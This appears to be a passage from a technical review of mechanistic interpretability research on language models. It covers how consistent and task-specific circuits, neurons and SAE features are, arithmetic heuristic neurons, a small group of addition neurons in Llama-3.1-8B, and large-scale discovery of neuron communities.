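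Heads and blocks recur on most examples, but ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neurons recur less consistently, but ablating a task's own neuron circuit does much more damage than ablating another task's. Mean ablation gave the same contrast, with slightly larger gaps for neurons.

The large units are consistent partly because there are so few of them. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top 10% is about 24 units. With integrated gradients, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks, depending on the task, so the circuits for unrelated tasks had to share most of their units. The overlap also depended heavily on the scoring method. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined units, while circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks shared 56%.

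The low reuse of neurons also needs to be read with caution. Ten per cent of Gemma-2-2B's neurons is about 24,000 per example, far more than the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed for agreement. Small errors probably determine which neurons make it into the bottom of each list, but the reuse measure counts all 24,000 equally. About 2,240 neurons in this model recurred in at least half the examples. Across the five models, ablating such recurring neurons reduced accuracy by more than ablating a random set of the same size, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy. The model therefore relies on a recurring core of neurons, and a measure that weighted neurons by their scores would probably show higher consistency.

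But the recurring neurons do not always determine the model's answer. On the indirect object task, ablating them left accuracy unchanged.

The researchers repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and found much the same trade-off as with neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the difference coming from addition. The specificity gaps were 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, with 226 features on average, probably in large part because the researchers took the top 10% of only those features with a nonzero score.

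On the indirect object task, ablating the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. A fall of 12 divides the probability by about 160,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the prompt's template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Each example's own set was also several times larger than the recurring one, which may explain part of the larger effect.

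Some trade-off between the two properties is unavoidable, since a unit that covers more cases will recur on more examples and also on more tasks. The experiments cover only models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers, so the trade-off might differ in larger models. Arithmetic is well suited to studying it more closely, because researchers can work out in advance which prompts a neuron should affect.

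### Comparing two years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small predicts the end year of a span, a task that Conmy and colleagues also used to test ACDC. If the first year is 1732, the second should end in a number above 32. On average, the model gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones.

The researchers found a circuit of seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads find the starting year and copy it to the end of the prompt. Two of the blocks raise the logits of all later years, and the final block mostly favours the next 50 or so. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with activations from prompts whose starting year ended in 01. The difference stayed at 72.7 points. When they replaced only the circuit's activations, it fell to −36.6, meaning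 the model gave impossible years more probability than possible ones.

The same circuit also worked on other tasks that require a greater-than comparison. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism goes beyond memorised examples but falls short of full mathematical competence.

The main units in this early result are very coarse. The four blocks contain 12,288 neurons, and blocks recur in the circuits for almost any task, so finding the same blocks again is weak evidence that the same neurons do the same job.

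### Neurons that follow simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. The prompts were arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four operators. Patching individual neurons in the second half of the network showed that a few had large effects. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer, was enough for high faithfulness.

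The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output direction raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call these patterns heuristics and think the model reaches an answer by adding up many weak contributions from them.

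To classify the neurons, the researchers listed the prompts that activated each neuron most and compared them with the prompts that should activate it under a given rule. They assigned the neuron to that rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator. They wrote the rules after looking at the activations and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

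Because of these neurons, reuse can be low even when every neuron has a stable job. If the answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 would matter on about 3% of prompts. It would appear in far fewer than half of the example circuits, so the reuse measure would treat it much like noise. A better test of consistency is whether the neuron does the same thing whenever its pattern occurs.

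Nikankin and colleagues ran a version of this test by ablating all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on average on prompts that didn't. It didn't fall further because some neurons stayed inactive on prompts that matched their pattern, and because other rules still supported the right answer. Ablating neurons from all the rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

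The rules also help to explain mistakes. On average, prompts that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, but the neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

About 45% of the important neurons in each operator's circuit were unique to that operator, and the rest also mattered for at least one other. As with shared heads, this overlap does not show whether a neuron does the same job for each operator.

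### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

One group of neurons seems to carry out the same operation on quite different questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than moving six steps around a cycle of 12 months.

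The researchers first looked for a few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, by training a small projection so that swapping only those directions between two prompts swapped the answers. In layer 18 this worked almost perfectly. They then measured how far each neuron's output direction d lies within that set of directions:

write score = ‖R d‖ / ‖d‖

Here R projects a vector onto the answer directions. A random output direction would score about 0.06 for the 16 directions used in addition. Feucht and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for hours, months and weekdays were among the 28 for addition, except one for hours.

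The table gives the model's accuracy on questions that look ahead at most one full cycle, when the researchers intervened on these 28 neurons.

| Task | Intact model | Rest of layer 18's neurons at zero | The 28 neurons at zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
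| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons make up 0.2% of the layer. Each neuron's activation repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 2 indicate that the answer is even, those with period 5 indicate that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and those with period 20 indicate that it could be 2, 22, 42 and so on. The longer periods narrow this down to 22. Zeroing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

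The same periods appear in all four tasks, although weeks have seven days and years have 12 months. Feucht and colleagues also copied the answer directions from sums into questions about months, and the model gave the month that matched the sum. When they copied the directions from questions about months into sums, the model output the sum itself, such as 14, and never a month.

These neurons would have a low specificity gap if the tasks included both weekdays and months, because ablating either circuit would damage both tasks. Yet "computes part of a sum" is a good label for all of them. A specificity score therefore depends on which tasks the researcher compares.

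The evidence is weaker for some wordings. When the question about hours mentioned a flight, the intact model was right 39.5% of the time. Keeping only the 28 neurons in their layer gave 20.3%, slightly worse than the 23.0% from zeroing them. Several of the alternative wordings were hard for the model, but on this one the group wasn't sufficient even within its own layer. The ablations also leave the other 31 layers intact. They cover only arithmetic, calendar and clock questions, so they can't show whether the neurons have other jobs in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues' descriptions of digit neurons in a closely related model mentioned lists and years, which is a reason to check.

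The results fit reasonably well with those of Nikankin and colleagues. Activating for every fifth sum is one of the simple patterns they describe, and their 3,200 neurons, spread across 16 layers, show many others. The two teams disagree mostly about whether to call the whole set a collection of rules or an addition mechanism.

### Looking for groups without choosing a task

Feucht and colleagues had to choose tasks before looking for neurons that the tasks share. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together across ordinary text, then worked out what each group does. Most of this team and some of the Feucht team work at Goodfire.

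They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token by

score = | a · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂a |

where a is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most probable next token. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

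The next step is to build a graph that connects two neurons if they appear in the same lists unusually often. Raw counts would mostly connect neurons that appear in many lists. For example, two neurons that each appear in 10% of 10 million lists would appear together about 100,000 times by chance, so 101,000 times would be only three or four standard deviations above chance. Two neurons that each appear in 1% of lists would appear together about 1,000 times by chance, so 1,500 times would be about 16 standard deviations above chance. Shilov and colleagues connected two neurons only if their count was at least eight standard deviations above chance.

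The Leiden clustering algorithm then divided the graph into groups with many strong edges inside them. It was run at six settings, from coarse to fine, and groups of up to 128 neurons were pooled. Seventeen "always on" neurons, which appeared in the lists for more than 20% of prompts, were left out.

They tested each group only on new prompts where at least one member was among the top-scoring neurons. For each test, they chose a set of layers containing members of the group, set neurons in those layers to zero at the last token, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after.

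- Group necessity: zeroing the group must change the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, must also give a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: zeroing everything in those layers except the group and the always-on neurons must leave the prediction nearly intact, with a divergence of at most 0.2.

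Without the layer test, any group of neurons would count as sufficient in a layer that the model could do without entirely. The test also rejects a group that matters only because other neurons in the same layers cancel its effect. Removing such a group alone would change the prediction, but removing it together with the neurons that cancel it would not.

### Six neurons for "an"

One of the groups makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". The full group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". Shilov and colleagues then drew 8,000 other prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and tested the six members in six layers between 2 and 14.

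Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, so the intact model's predicted words lost, on a weighted average, more than 99% of their probability. After "Diagnostic services play an", for instance, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Keeping the six and four always-on neurons while zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

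Removing all the neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones did less harm (median 3.15) than removing only the six neurons. Some of the other neurons may push towards words that don't fit "an", and the six neurons normally outweigh them.

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts that the group had passed, keeping the rest of the six layers at zero.

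| Members of the group kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.65 |
| All except the layer 14, layer 5 and layer 12 neurons | 2.20 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| Only the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the effect by itself, but the other five can replace it, which Shilov and colleagues call redundant voting. A search that removed one neuron at a time would have missed all six, even though ablating them together shows that the behaviour depends on them. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

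The 99.7% figure is good evidence that the six neurons work as a group almost only after "an", but not that each neuron works only there. If the layer 14 neuron also helped with another behaviour alongside neurons outside the group, the group would fail the sufficiency test on those prompts, so the count would leave them out. The clustering makes such a second role harder to notice because it puts each neuron in only one group at each setting.

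### What counts as an explained prompt

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts. To see how much of this could be luck, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which preserves every group's size and layers. In a smaller run with a million prompts, at least one shuffled group passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. The real groups did clearly better, but the comparison is needed because the tests give each prompt many chances to match some group in some set of layers.

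A prompt counts as explained even if the group accounts for only one layer's contribution. For "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x", a group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supports the answer 47. The tests suggest that the other neurons in those four layers add little, but they don't show how the model processed the numbers, which heads moved them to the end of the prompt, or what the other 28 layers contribute. So the 10.3% includes predictions for which the researchers have only part of the circuit. The share falls to 8.7% if one group must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least 12.

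Many of the behaviours are also simple. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 groups from one setting that had each passed for at least ten prompts. It assigned 42% to common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% to lowering the probability of a particular word. Only 3% concerned grammar, but these covered 15% of the prompts that any classified group explained. Retrieval and computation made up less than 4%. The researchers warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

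### No small group, or a missed one?

The remaining 90% of prompts mixes predictions that no small group of neurons supports with predictions whose group the search missed.

The method certainly misses some groups. It looks only at the last token, so it can't find neurons that process the numbers in a sum at earlier positions. It keeps only five neurons per layer, although Feucht and colleagues found 28 for addition in layer 18 alone. The addition group it found, eight neurons in two layers, is probably only part of the mechanism. The score also ranks some relevant neurons too low. Shilov and colleagues recovered only 17 of the 28 addition neurons from the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18, though they recovered 14 of 15 for weekdays.

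More text and more clustering settings don't seem to raise coverage much. Coverage was nearly as high with one million prompts as with 10 million, although the two runs used different test prompts. Using 14 clustering settings instead of six raised it only from 10.28% to 10.37%. Rare behaviours could still be missing, since finding them would barely change the total.

The choice of score made a much larger difference. Ranking neurons by activation alone covered 2.7% of prompts, ranking them by gradient alone covered 6.3%, and ranking them by the product of the two covered 9.9%. The comparison didn't include RelP or integrated gradients, so a better score might reveal more groups.

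A researcher could look for the group directly, one behaviour at a time. They could collect thousands of prompts that require the behaviour, rank the neurons on those prompts alone, and restore them in order while the other neurons in the chosen layers stay at zero. If restoring 20 neurons brings back the prediction on new prompts, the search missed a small group. If it takes 5,000 under every ranking method, the model probably spreads the behaviour over many neurons, although a few directions that combine those neurons could still describe it.
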